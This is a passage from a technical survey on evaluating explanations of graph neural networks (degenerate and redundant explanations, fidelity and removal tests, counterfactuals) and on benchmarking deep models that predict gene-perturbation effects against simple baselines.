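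Trivial explanations work well for motif tasks. If the rule is "the graph contains a house", the smallest subgraph with the same label is a house, and its presence guarantees the label whatever else the graph contains. Planted-motif benchmarks therefore test self-explainable models on the kind of task that suits them best.

Other rules cause problems. One rule might approve an electricity grid if it has at least one cable, and another only if every station has a cable. For any grid that passes both, the trivial explanation under either rule is any single cable. A user could see the explanations for every such grid and still not know which rule the model applies.

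A trivial explanation can even get the lowest possible faithfulness score. Suppose the rule requires only one cable and the grid has ten. Deleting the cable in the explanation never changes the prediction, because nine remain. The explanation is sufficient but not necessary, so a score that requires both is zero.

As a remedy, Azzolin and colleagues add a second channel, a simple readable rule based on the nodes' features, and let the model learn when to use it. For a task such as counting stations of each type, the rule could count the stations while the subgraph shows patterns of connections. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combined models performed at least as well as ordinary self-explainable models.

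### Correct predictions with degenerate explanations

The 2025 proof assumes that the classifier would label any graph correctly, including a small fragment. In practice the extractor and the classifier learn together, so the classifier may learn to treat a fragment as a code for a label. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that this can produce a degenerate explanation, meaning one unrelated to how the model reached its output.

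In their example, each graph has a varying number of red and blue nodes, and the task is to say whether blue nodes are in the majority. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then outputs the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier has learned that violet means "blue majority" and green means "no blue majority".

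The model always predicts correctly, but its explanation is always a single node that is irrelevant to the task. The extractor determines the class from the whole graph. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier would give another perfect model with the opposite explanations. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five kinds of self-explainable model, including CAL, GSAT and SMGNN, can reach the lowest possible loss while giving irrelevant explanations like these. Their proof assumes that the same set of nodes, one for each class, appears in every graph, but they extend it to some cases without such nodes.

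Faithfulness tests can miss this. One common test deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In a graph with five red and three blue nodes, the explanation is the green node. Deleting everything else leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue is still not in the majority, the extractor outputs green again, and the explanation passes. A test that deletes only edges would miss both the green and violet explanations, because the model only counts nodes.

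People can also deliberately plant degenerate explanations in a model, and Azzolin and colleagues used such models to test measures meant to reject false explanations. They tried up to 50 changes to each graph and counted how many of the false explanations each measure rejected. Each of five established measures rejected almost none on at least one dataset. Three failed on the red and blue graphs, one on sentences and one on molecules.

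Their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation R and puts back different selections from the rest of the graph:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

Here d measures the difference between two predictions, and G′ is any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original. In the example with five red and three blue nodes, G′ could contain the green node, two red nodes and all three blue ones. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation.

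Checking every possible selection of nodes is usually impossible. Even this example, with nine nodes outside the explanation, has 512 selections, and each further node doubles the number. The software therefore tries a limited number of them. Wherever an older measure rejected almost none of the false explanations, EST rejected about half or more. With more attempts, its rejection rate rose to about 65%, so it can still miss about a third. The other measures either didn't improve with more attempts or levelled off at about 17%.

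Azzolin and colleagues then trained models normally to see whether degenerate explanations arise without manipulation. The DIR model keeps a fixed share of the nodes as its explanation. The table leaves out two models that predicted too poorly to analyse.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100% | 59% |
| | DIR | 98% | 70% |
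| | SMGNN | 99% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 95% | 2% |
| | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% |
| Mutagenic molecules | GSAT | 81% | 65% |
| | SMGNN | 78% | 75% |
| Positive or negative sentences | GSAT | 84% | 0% |
| | DIR | 83% | 50% |
| | SMGNN | 83% | 4% |

In seven of the ten cases, EST rejected about half or more of the explanations. For example, SMGNN recognised digits while highlighting background pixels, and DIR classified sentences while highlighting punctuation and words such as "the". But SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the same sentences, and GSAT highlighted the digits themselves. GSAT's perfect result on sentences is less impressive because it output the entire sentence as the explanation.

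These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favour small explanations, and allowed DIR only 1% of the nodes on the red and blue graphs, compared with 50% in its usual setting. EST may also reject a faithful explanation if a partial graph is so unusual that the network misclassifies it. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer bad explanations. The results do show that a model can predict well and still give a degenerate explanation that nobody intended.

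### Redundant and unstable explanations

Allowing larger explanations creates a different problem. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that models trained from different random starts give different explanations, and traced this to weak limits on explanation size. When the limit is loose, a model can include irrelevant edges with little penalty, and each training run includes different ones. EST can't detect this, because an explanation with all the relevant edges and some irrelevant ones is still sufficient. Tai and colleagues propose combining the explanations of several models, which increases computation by about 400% with five models.

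If someone feeds a model's explanation back in as the input, the model may select different edges the second time. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) link this self-inconsistency to a lack of faithfulness and find that it mostly affects edges that the benchmarks label as unimportant. They reduce it with further training that penalises the difference between the first and second explanations, and report better explanations across several benchmarks.

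Tai, Liu and colleagues identify the cause. An edge's score depends on the states of its two nodes, which depend on messages from other nodes. Weakening the edges outside the explanation changes those messages and therefore the scores. They propose that some edges keep their scores because the network has learned a firm signal for them, while the scores of others depend mainly on their surroundings.

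This suggests a cheap correction, which Tai and colleagues call self-denoising. The software runs the model a second time and lowers an edge's score in proportion to how much it changed:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η × change) × first score )

The constant η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose η is 1, and a relevant edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while an irrelevant one scores 0.85 and then 0.35. The irrelevant edge ranked higher at first, but the corrected scores are 0.78 for the relevant edge and 0.43 for the irrelevant one.

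Self-denoising brought the explanations closer to the known answers in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The largest gain was for GAT on benzene, from 83.5% to 87.4%, while CAL improved from 77.6% to 79.1% on the same data. The method required only 4–6% more computation. But results on a separate measure of faithfulness were mixed. For GAT on mutagenicity, the error on this measure rose from 0.37% to 1.22%.

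A stricter size limit is not a simple fix for redundancy. When Tai and colleagues increased SMGNN's penalty on BA-2Motifs, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%, and even the scores of the important edges became unstable. Azzolin and colleagues also found degenerate explanations under strong pressure to keep explanations small.

A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. In the example with red and blue nodes, feeding the green node back into the model produces the green node again. This explanation is self-consistent, but it leaves out the nodes the model counted to reach its answer.

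## Tests that remove edges and measure the change in output

The correct explanation is known for artificial graphs and a few collections of molecules. For other data, researchers usually test an explanation by removing edges, running the network again and measuring how much its output changes. The result depends on how they remove the edges.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In the necessity test, researchers remove the explanation and keep the rest of the graph. In the sufficiency test, they keep only the explanation. If G is the graph, R is the explanation and P(y | G) is the probability that the network gives its predicted class y, the two scores are

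Fid+ = P(y | G) − P(y | G without R)

Fid− = P(y | G) − P(y | R)

Fid+, a form of deletion fidelity, is the change in output after removing the edges ranked most important. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a Fid− near zero.

Suppose a network predicts whether a hospital with two supply lines, A and B, will keep its power. One version gives a probability of 0.95 if at least one line is present and 0.05 otherwise. Another version gives 0.95 only if both are present.

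| Explanation | Either line is enough: Fid+ | Either line is enough: Fid− | Both lines needed: Fid+ | Both lines needed: Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lines A and B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Line A alone is sufficient but not necessary in the first version, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. The two lines together get perfect scores in both versions, so we can't tell from these scores which rule the network follows.

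Removing edges can also produce explanations. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) describe occlusion, which scores each edge by how much the output changes when that edge alone is removed. If either of two edges is enough to produce the prediction, occlusion scores both zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

The scores also favour large explanations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that an explanation that includes the whole graph gets the best possible score on both tests. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only if their explanations are about the same size.

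### Graphs unlike the training data

These tests make a network classify fragments of graphs, although it was trained on complete ones. In MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules, the known explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitrogen group with only two edges, and no training example consists of that group alone. If the prediction changes when the other edges are removed, the cause may be that the fragment is unlike the training graphs rather than that the missing edges mattered. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

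Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found that a network's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. They also ran the sufficiency test on explanations whose quality they already knew. A deliberately wrong explanation, the inverse of the known answer, scored best on a set of handwritten digits, and random edges scored best on one set of artificial graphs.

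Their remedy is to remove the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, continue training the network on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls, the removed edges contained information that the network could not get elsewhere.

One test of the method used artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Accuracy fell even when the irrelevant edges were removed first, but once the model was retrained, it fell only when relevant edges were removed. On most datasets, however, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the known explanation, and several popular methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, did no better than random.

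A test that retrains the network after removing edges measures what information the remaining edges contain, rather than what the original network used. The retrained network can use any information that remains. If edges A and B always appear together in the data, a network retrained without A can rely on B and lose no accuracy, even if the original network relied only on A.

Retraining can also reveal the class to the network. If an explanation method removes two edges from every toxic molecule and four from every harmless one, the retrained network may be able to predict the class from the number of missing edges. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) examined retraining with four explanation methods and five datasets. The results varied with the dataset and the network, and the paper concludes that retraining can't serve as a general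 benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues keep the network unchanged and remove fewer edges. Their randomised Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of, say, 10%, and averages the change in output over many draws. The randomised Fid− keeps all of the explanation's edges and deletes a random 10% of the others. The resulting graphs look much more like the training data.

In the hospital example, the randomised Fid+ for lines A and B is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 if either line is enough, because both must be removed before the prediction changes. If both are needed, it is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. So this version distinguishes the two rules, but it gives a very low score to a correct explanation when the edges can replace one another.

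To test their scores, Zheng and colleagues took known explanations and damaged them by varying amounts, dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. A perfect Fid+ would fall steadily as the damage increased, giving a rank correlation of −1. These are the results for GCN, one of the networks without attention:

| Dataset | Ordinary Fid+ | Randomised Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
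| Trees with grids | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Houses and cycles (BA-2Motifs) | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Mutagenic molecules (MUTAG) | −0.19 | −1.00 |

With another network, GIN, the randomised score was just as good on three of the datasets. On trees with grids, both scores ranked the explanations exactly backwards, with a correlation of +1.00. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN had not learned that task well. If so, the known explanation was the wrong standard for judging what the network did.

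Zheng, Shirani and colleagues later combined small removals with retraining in *F-Fidelity* (2024). They train a copy of the network further on inputs with random parts missing, then remove no more in the test than was removed in training. No explanation method influences this training, so the pattern of missing parts can't reveal the answer, and the same copy can be used to compare all methods. In one image test where the ideal correlation was again −1, the ordinary score had a correlation of 0.81, retraining 0.99, random removal alone 0.20 and the combination −0.60. The main experiments used images, time series and text rather than graphs. The results also strictly describe the copy rather than the original network, which may rely on different features.

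### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Even with no distribution problem, "remove an edge" can mean two things. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing its message. After a deletion, the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph's connections, including the weights of the surviving edges. Silencing sets the message to zero and leaves all the weights unchanged.

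Take a node that averages the messages of three neighbours, so each has a coefficient of 1/3. If we delete two of the edges, the survivor's coefficient rises to 1. If we silence them instead, it stays at 1/3. With messages of 12, 6 and 3, the original average is 7, and removal gives:

| Neighbours removed | Result after deletion | Result after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 5 |
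| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 and 6 | 3 | 1 |

Removing the neighbour that sends 3 raises the result under one procedure and lowers it under the other. The same happens with attention. In the earlier substation example, the attention layer gave the substation a state of 6.7. Deleting the factory's edge raises this to 7.3, because most of the factory's weight shifts to the plant. Silencing the factory's message lowers it to 5.5.

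Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing always give the same result if every layer meets two conditions: adding a zero message changes nothing, and no edge's coefficient depends on which other edges exist. GIN meets both because it adds up neighbours' messages. Averaging fails the first because a zero message still counts towards the number of messages. GCN fails the second because it scales messages by the number of connections, and GATv2 fails it because it uses attention.

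They then tested whether the difference affects the evaluation of explanations. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four artificial and five real, with GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks of two to five layers. For each combination of dataset and network type they ran, they trained 40 networks, ten at each depth from different random starts. They explained up to 50 test graphs for each network.

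Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges using integrated gradients, which turns the edges up gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. One version adjusts the edges before the network computes its weights, as deletion does, and the other adjusts only the messages, as silencing does. They scored both rankings under both deletion and silencing, removing the top 10% to 50% of edges and recording the fall in the network's raw score for its predicted class. They summarised each result as the area under the curve.

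GIN served as a control because deletion and silencing must give the same result in it. The results agreed to within 0.00001 in all nine GIN combinations. The main comparison covered eleven combinations of GCN or GATv2 with a dataset and excluded networks that had learned too little.

In ten of the 11, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on whether the test deleted edges or silenced them. In nine of those ten, each ranking did better than the other on the test that matched how it was built. The table shows five of the 11, and positive numbers mean the matching ranking did better.

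| Dataset and network | Deletion ranking's lead when edges are deleted | Silencing ranking's lead when messages are silenced | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

A sum of zero would mean that one ranking's lead over the other was the same in both tests. On Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking did better in both tests, but its lead was much larger when the test silenced messages. BA-2Motifs is the only one of the 11 whose sum is not clearly different from zero. Its sum varied with depth, from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

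Other choices also mattered. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the predicted class's lead over the other classes instead of its raw score, the dependence appeared in nine combinations. When they removed both directions of an edge together, it appeared in all 11. They also scored rankings from GNNExplainer, a widely used method that learns a mask over the edges, under both deletion and silencing, and the scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. They treat this part as exploratory because GNNExplainer often produced quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph.

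Only three of the 11 combinations used attention, and all three involved molecules, so the size of the effect in other attention networks is uncertain. The proof and the small examples don't depend on that sample.

Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either procedure correct in general. Deletion suits the question of what the network would predict for a grid without a certain cable, while silencing suits the question of whether the prediction used the message that came along the cable. Both questions apply to Meng's map, since a planner may want to know what happens if a link disappears, but a line's thickness is supposed to show how much influence travelled along it. Anyone running a removal test on the map would have to state which question they were testing.

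The earlier attention experiments also differ in this respect. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, as deleting an edge would. Shin and colleagues set an edge's score to zero before the softmax. This neither deletes nor silences the edge, because its message keeps some weight.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common faithfulness scores are all computed by changing part of the graph, measuring how far the prediction moves, and averaging the result. The scores differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the movement. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, an explanation's score can range over the whole scale depending on which changes are allowed.

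In one experiment by Azzolin and colleagues, the model LECI beat GSAT by 81 to 78 on sufficiency when the changes included swapping the graph outside the explanation for part of another graph, but GSAT won by 84 to 82 when the only change was deleting random edges. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the result mainly shows that a close ranking is easy to reverse. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could exploit this by choosing settings that make its explanations look faithful and not disclosing them.

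Some necessity scores also don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. For example, if a one-layer network predicts something about the node at one end of a ten-node chain, only the edge next to that node can affect the prediction. An explanation with just this edge gets the same Fid+ as one with all nine edges, because deleting the edges in either explanation cuts the node off. The randomised version of Fid+ has the same flaw, since it deletes the relevant edge with the same probability however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

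Azzolin and colleagues fix this by deleting a set number of edges from the explanation. If that number is one, the test always deletes the relevant edge from the short explanation but does so only one time in nine from the long one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the randomised score rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their own score fell from 54 to 34, as it should.

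They also question whether perfect faithfulness is worth having. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. In an injective network, which always gives different states to nodes with different surroundings, deleting any edge within the network's reach alters the output, if only slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is therefore everything within L steps of the node, where L is the number of layers. For a prediction about a whole graph, it is the whole graph.

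Such an explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so it can't help us find out what that is. A useful explanation of an injective network has to ignore effects below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

The proof does not cover self-explainable models, whose classifier is supposed to receive only the explanation. In practice, the classifier often receives other information too. The model may give irrelevant edges a low score instead of zero, or the node states may already contain messages from the rest of the graph. Basing the final prediction only on nodes in the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing the scores of irrelevant edges to exactly zero was riskier, and in one case cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%.

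### The smallest change that flips a prediction

Researchers can also use edge removal to find counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes that would flip a prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, do this for predictions about single nodes. If A is the table of connections around the node, x is the node's features and P is a table of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each edge, they look for a P such that

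f(A, x) ≠ f(P ⊙ A, x)

The sign ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The software starts with every edge in place and gives each one an adjustable number. It changes these numbers to push the prediction away from the original class, with a penalty for each edge deleted. After each step, it rounds the numbers to ones and zeros and runs the original network on the resulting graph. It keeps the smallest set of deletions that changes the predicted class.

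Lucic and colleagues tested this method on three artificial datasets with planted motifs. The method found a counterfactual for most nodes, deleted fewer than three edges on average, and was at least 94% accurate when compared with the motifs. Unlike many other methods, it doesn't need the user to choose the size of the explanation in advance.

Deleting edges can't always flip a prediction. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, describe a network that approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 5 and she has more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the network rejects her. Deleting connections moves her further from the threshold, but adding one gets her approved. Their method therefore allows both additions and deletions. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents a method that can also change the nodes' features. *A Comparative Study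 of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several recent methods combine additions and deletions.

Zhang and colleagues choose which edges to add using techniques for attacking neural networks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, and on graphs, adding as few as two well-chosen edges can be enough. The search is nearly the same as for a counterfactual explanation, because both look for a small change that flips the prediction. Lucic and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, since an adversarial example is meant to fool the network and a counterfactual explanation is meant to explain it.

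Intent does not help a user who sees only the result. If linking Alice to a billionaire gets her approved, the change may explain the network's rule or expose a weakness in it, and could easily do both. Lucic and colleagues cite their high accuracy as evidence that their counterfactuals are not adversarial, but that check requires a planted motif. Zhang and colleagues penalise unnatural changes, such as a sudden jump in a node's number of connections. This makes the suggested changes more realistic, but the flipped prediction is still a fact about the network. A fourth connection would get Alice approved, but it might not make her any more likely to repay the loan.

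### What a removal test establishes

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting deletion fidelity state how they removed the edges, which output they measured, for which class, and whether they removed both directions of each edge. The number of edges removed and the result for random edges matter too. With these details, a removal test establishes a causal fact about the model, namely how much a specific change to the input or the computation moved a specific output on a specific graph. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not rule this out, because the test makes the change and measures its effect instead of predicting the effect from a score.

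In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) stress that an explanation can have high fidelity and still miss the real causes in the process that produced the data. Instead of measuring fidelity, they train new networks to rely on the parts that an explanation highlights, then test them on different data, such as heavier molecules than those in the training set. The score is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network. The method assumes that real causes keep predicting the outcome when conditions change and that misleading clues do not. An explanation that highlights a misleading clue would also score well if the clue held in all the test data.

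A good score also doesn't mean that an explanation is the only one. Some degenerate explanations pass the sufficiency test, but several explanations can score equally well even when each contains only edges the network uses. Suppose the hospital has three supply lines, A, B and C, and the network gives a probability of 0.95 if at least two are present and 0.05 otherwise. The explanations "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" each have a Fid+ of 0.90 and a Fid− of 0, the best possible scores in this example.

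An engineer who saw only the first of these might wrongly conclude that the network ignores C and depends on both A and B. The network treats all three lines alike, and removing any one of them does not change the output. Running it on all eight combinations of lines would reveal the rule, but a graph with 30 edges has more than a billion combinations.

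## Counterfactual predictions compared with real interventions

Removing an edge from a graph model's input shows how the model's output changes. Testing whether the real system would change in the same way requires intervening on that system and measuring the result. This is rarely possible with power failures or air strikes, but biologists routinely do it with genes, so gene experiments are a good test of a learned model's counterfactual predictions.

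### How GEARS predicts the effect of changing a gene

A gene's expression is how actively a cell uses that gene. Researchers estimate it by counting the RNA copies the cell has made from the gene. A perturbation raises or lowers the expression of a chosen gene, usually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers perturb different genes in different cells and then measure the expression of thousands of genes in each cell.

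Cells receive perturbations largely at random, so confounding is a much smaller problem than in the repair records. But measuring a cell destroys it, and nobody can observe the same cell both with and without the perturbation. Researchers therefore compare group averages, which lets them answer questions about interventions but not about counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, present a graph model for perturbations that nobody has tried. It works in four steps:

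1. The software builds two graphs with genes as nodes. The co-expression graph joins genes whose expression rises and falls together. The pathway graph joins genes that take part in the same biological processes, according to a public database called Gene Ontology. If one gene belongs to pathways 1, 2 and 3 and another to 2, 3 and 4, they share two pathways out of four, a similarity of 0.5. Each gene keeps edges only to the genes most similar to it.
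2. A GNN on the co-expression graph computes a "response" state for each gene, which describes how the gene reacts to perturbations. A GNN on the pathway graph computes an "effect" state, which describes what perturbing that gene does to others.
3. To predict a perturbation, the model adds up the effect states of the perturbed genes, passes the total through a small network, and combines the result with every gene's response state.
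4. Further layers turn these into a predicted change for each gene, taking into account the changes predicted for the other genes. The software adds the changes to the expression of an unperturbed cell.

If no training experiment perturbed a gene, GEARS computes the gene's effect state mainly from its neighbours in the pathway graph. An edge means that two genes are similar, not that one controls the other, so the prediction is an educated guess based on similar genes. It is less reliable for genes with few connections. GEARS therefore also outputs an uncertainty score, which tends to be higher where its predictions are worse.

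Roohani and colleagues tested GEARS on genes withheld from training, using two datasets with 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations. On the 20 genes that changed most in each experiment, its mean squared error was 30–50% lower than the other methods'. For pairs of genes, the improvement was largest, at 53%, when neither gene had been perturbed in the training data.

For single-gene perturbations, the comparison methods were a prediction of no change, a linear model based on an inferred gene network, and an earlier neural network called CPA. They did not include the average result of the training perturbations, which later proved hard to outperform.

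### Simple baselines that deep models failed to beat

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested GEARS, CPA and five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from many cells. Two of the five, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict the effects of perturbations. The other three needed an extra linear layer for the task.

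In the first test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data on perturbations of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, with expression measured for 19,264 genes. They trained the models on all the single perturbations and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the error on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

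One baseline predicted no change from unperturbed cells. The other, the additive baseline, simply added the two single effects:

prediction for A and B = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the average expression after perturbing gene A alone and gene B alone, and y_0 is the average without perturbation, all on a logarithmic scale. If perturbing A raises some other gene's expression by 1.0 and perturbing B raises it by 0.5, the baseline, which uses no data on pairs, predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair.

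All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

Addition can't predict genetic interactions, where a pair's effect differs from what its two single effects would lead us to expect. In the example, a measured rise of 0.4 would be a "buffering" interaction and a rise of 3 a "synergistic" one. The full data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, about 4%. None of the deep models found interactions better than the no-change baseline, though doing so could have justified their complexity. That baseline "predicts" buffering wherever the single effects are large. The models rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were even more rarely right.

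The second test was about single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, in three datasets. One baseline was the average expression across the training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of expression values, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. Each row of G contains ten numbers that describe a measured gene, and each row of P contains ten numbers that describe a perturbed gene. W is a learned matrix that connects G and P, and b contains each measured gene's average. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

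The same linear model consistently beat all the other approaches when P came from perturbation experiments in a different cell line (a population of cells that laboratories grow indefinitely). Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only a little, so real interventions in a related system were more useful than a much larger amount of observational data.

For most genes, the predictions of three foundation models did not vary across perturbations, and those of GEARS varied much less than the measurements did. Meng's consistency loss would reward this lack of variation, even though here it was a sign that the models had failed.

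Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that careless use of the models explains the results. However, their study covers only four datasets from two cell lines. Other studies found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. Viñas Torné and colleagues found in *Systema* that simple averages performed about as well as GEARS, CPA and scGPT on ten datasets.

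### The dispute about metrics

The main reply is that the usual metrics give high scores to nonspecific predictions. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to two features of the data.

Most perturbations change few genes, so a model that finds the changes can still score worse than a prediction of no change when error is summed over all genes. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A model that finds all 20 changes but makes a random error of about 0.15 on every gene has a total squared error of about 22.5. On the 20 affected genes alone, the model's error is about 0.45, compared with 20 for predicting no change.

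Perturbed cells also often differ from unperturbed ones in ways that have little to do with the chosen gene. A common score, Pearson delta, correlates the predicted and measured differences from unperturbed cells. A model can do well on this score for every perturbation by predicting only the difference that all perturbations share. Workshop slides by Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber, published by EMBL (2025), also describe this problem and the proposal to measure differences from the average perturbed cell instead.

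In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using positive controls (predictions that should score well) and negative controls (predictions that should score badly). Mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed to separate the two. On metrics that did separate them, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline.

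This is a good explanation for the strong scores of the average. It is less convincing for the additive baseline, whose predictions differ from pair to pair and which deep models only sometimes beat. A model built for the task, described in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), scored 0.449 on pairs, compared with 0.442 for the additive baseline.

Poor metrics can also make deep models look better than they are. Zhu and Jerby (2025), in *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, found that widely used metrics make trivial models look predictive, although they also report that their own model beats GEARS and scGPT. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) describes an error in some evaluations, which copy one predicted profile many times to match the number of measured cells.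 A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence, so weak predicted effects appear significant.

Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* found that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of evaluations across nine datasets, so an overall average mixes easy cases with hard ones. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted each gene's most common outcome regardless of the perturbation. These predictions were right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but their accuracy fell sharply on the full data.

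Public competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers keep the answers secret. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, measured 300 perturbations in human stem cells for its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all metrics. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, although models had improved at telling perturbations apart. Entrants also found they could raise one score by making all their predicted changes larger.

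The 2026 challenge was harder because entrants received only unperturbed data for the cell lines whose responses they had to predict (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could use any other data they had, and nearly all of the 300 perturbations in the final test already had published results in other cell lines. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that its laboratory had won.

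According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from real perturbation results in other cell lines and adjusted them to the new one. Two independent researchers came second without a pretrained foundation model, using 222 public datasets. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, but combined its output with experimental results. Arc's analysis of the validation round found two weaknesses:

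| | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of different cell lines' responses to the same perturbation | 0.55 | 0.77–0.89 (ten leading models) |
| Genes that change significantly per perturbation | 22–44 | about 500 (winner), 122–136 (third place) |

The models had learned what cell lines have in common better than what is particular to each. The second row also shows a risk in scoring only the genes that changed. A model that correctly predicts all 20 real changes and wrongly predicts 480 more would get a perfect score.

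Reviewers have not settled whether deep models predict better than simple ones. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that "the jury is still out", and *AI for Biologists* (2026) attributes part of the reported tie to the metrics. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that deep models can carry information beyond an average, but that the most reliable predictions depend heavily on experiments in which researchers made the same change elsewhere.

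A model that predicts the effects of perturbations well may still fail to identify which perturbation caused a given result. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested this reverse task on unfamiliar cell lines, where GEARS and scGPT performed close to chance. Models with similar accuracy can also predict different effects. The method presented in *GPerturb* matched GEARS's correlation with the measurements on pairs of genes, but the two methods did not always predict the same direction of change.

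### What records can prove about a simulator

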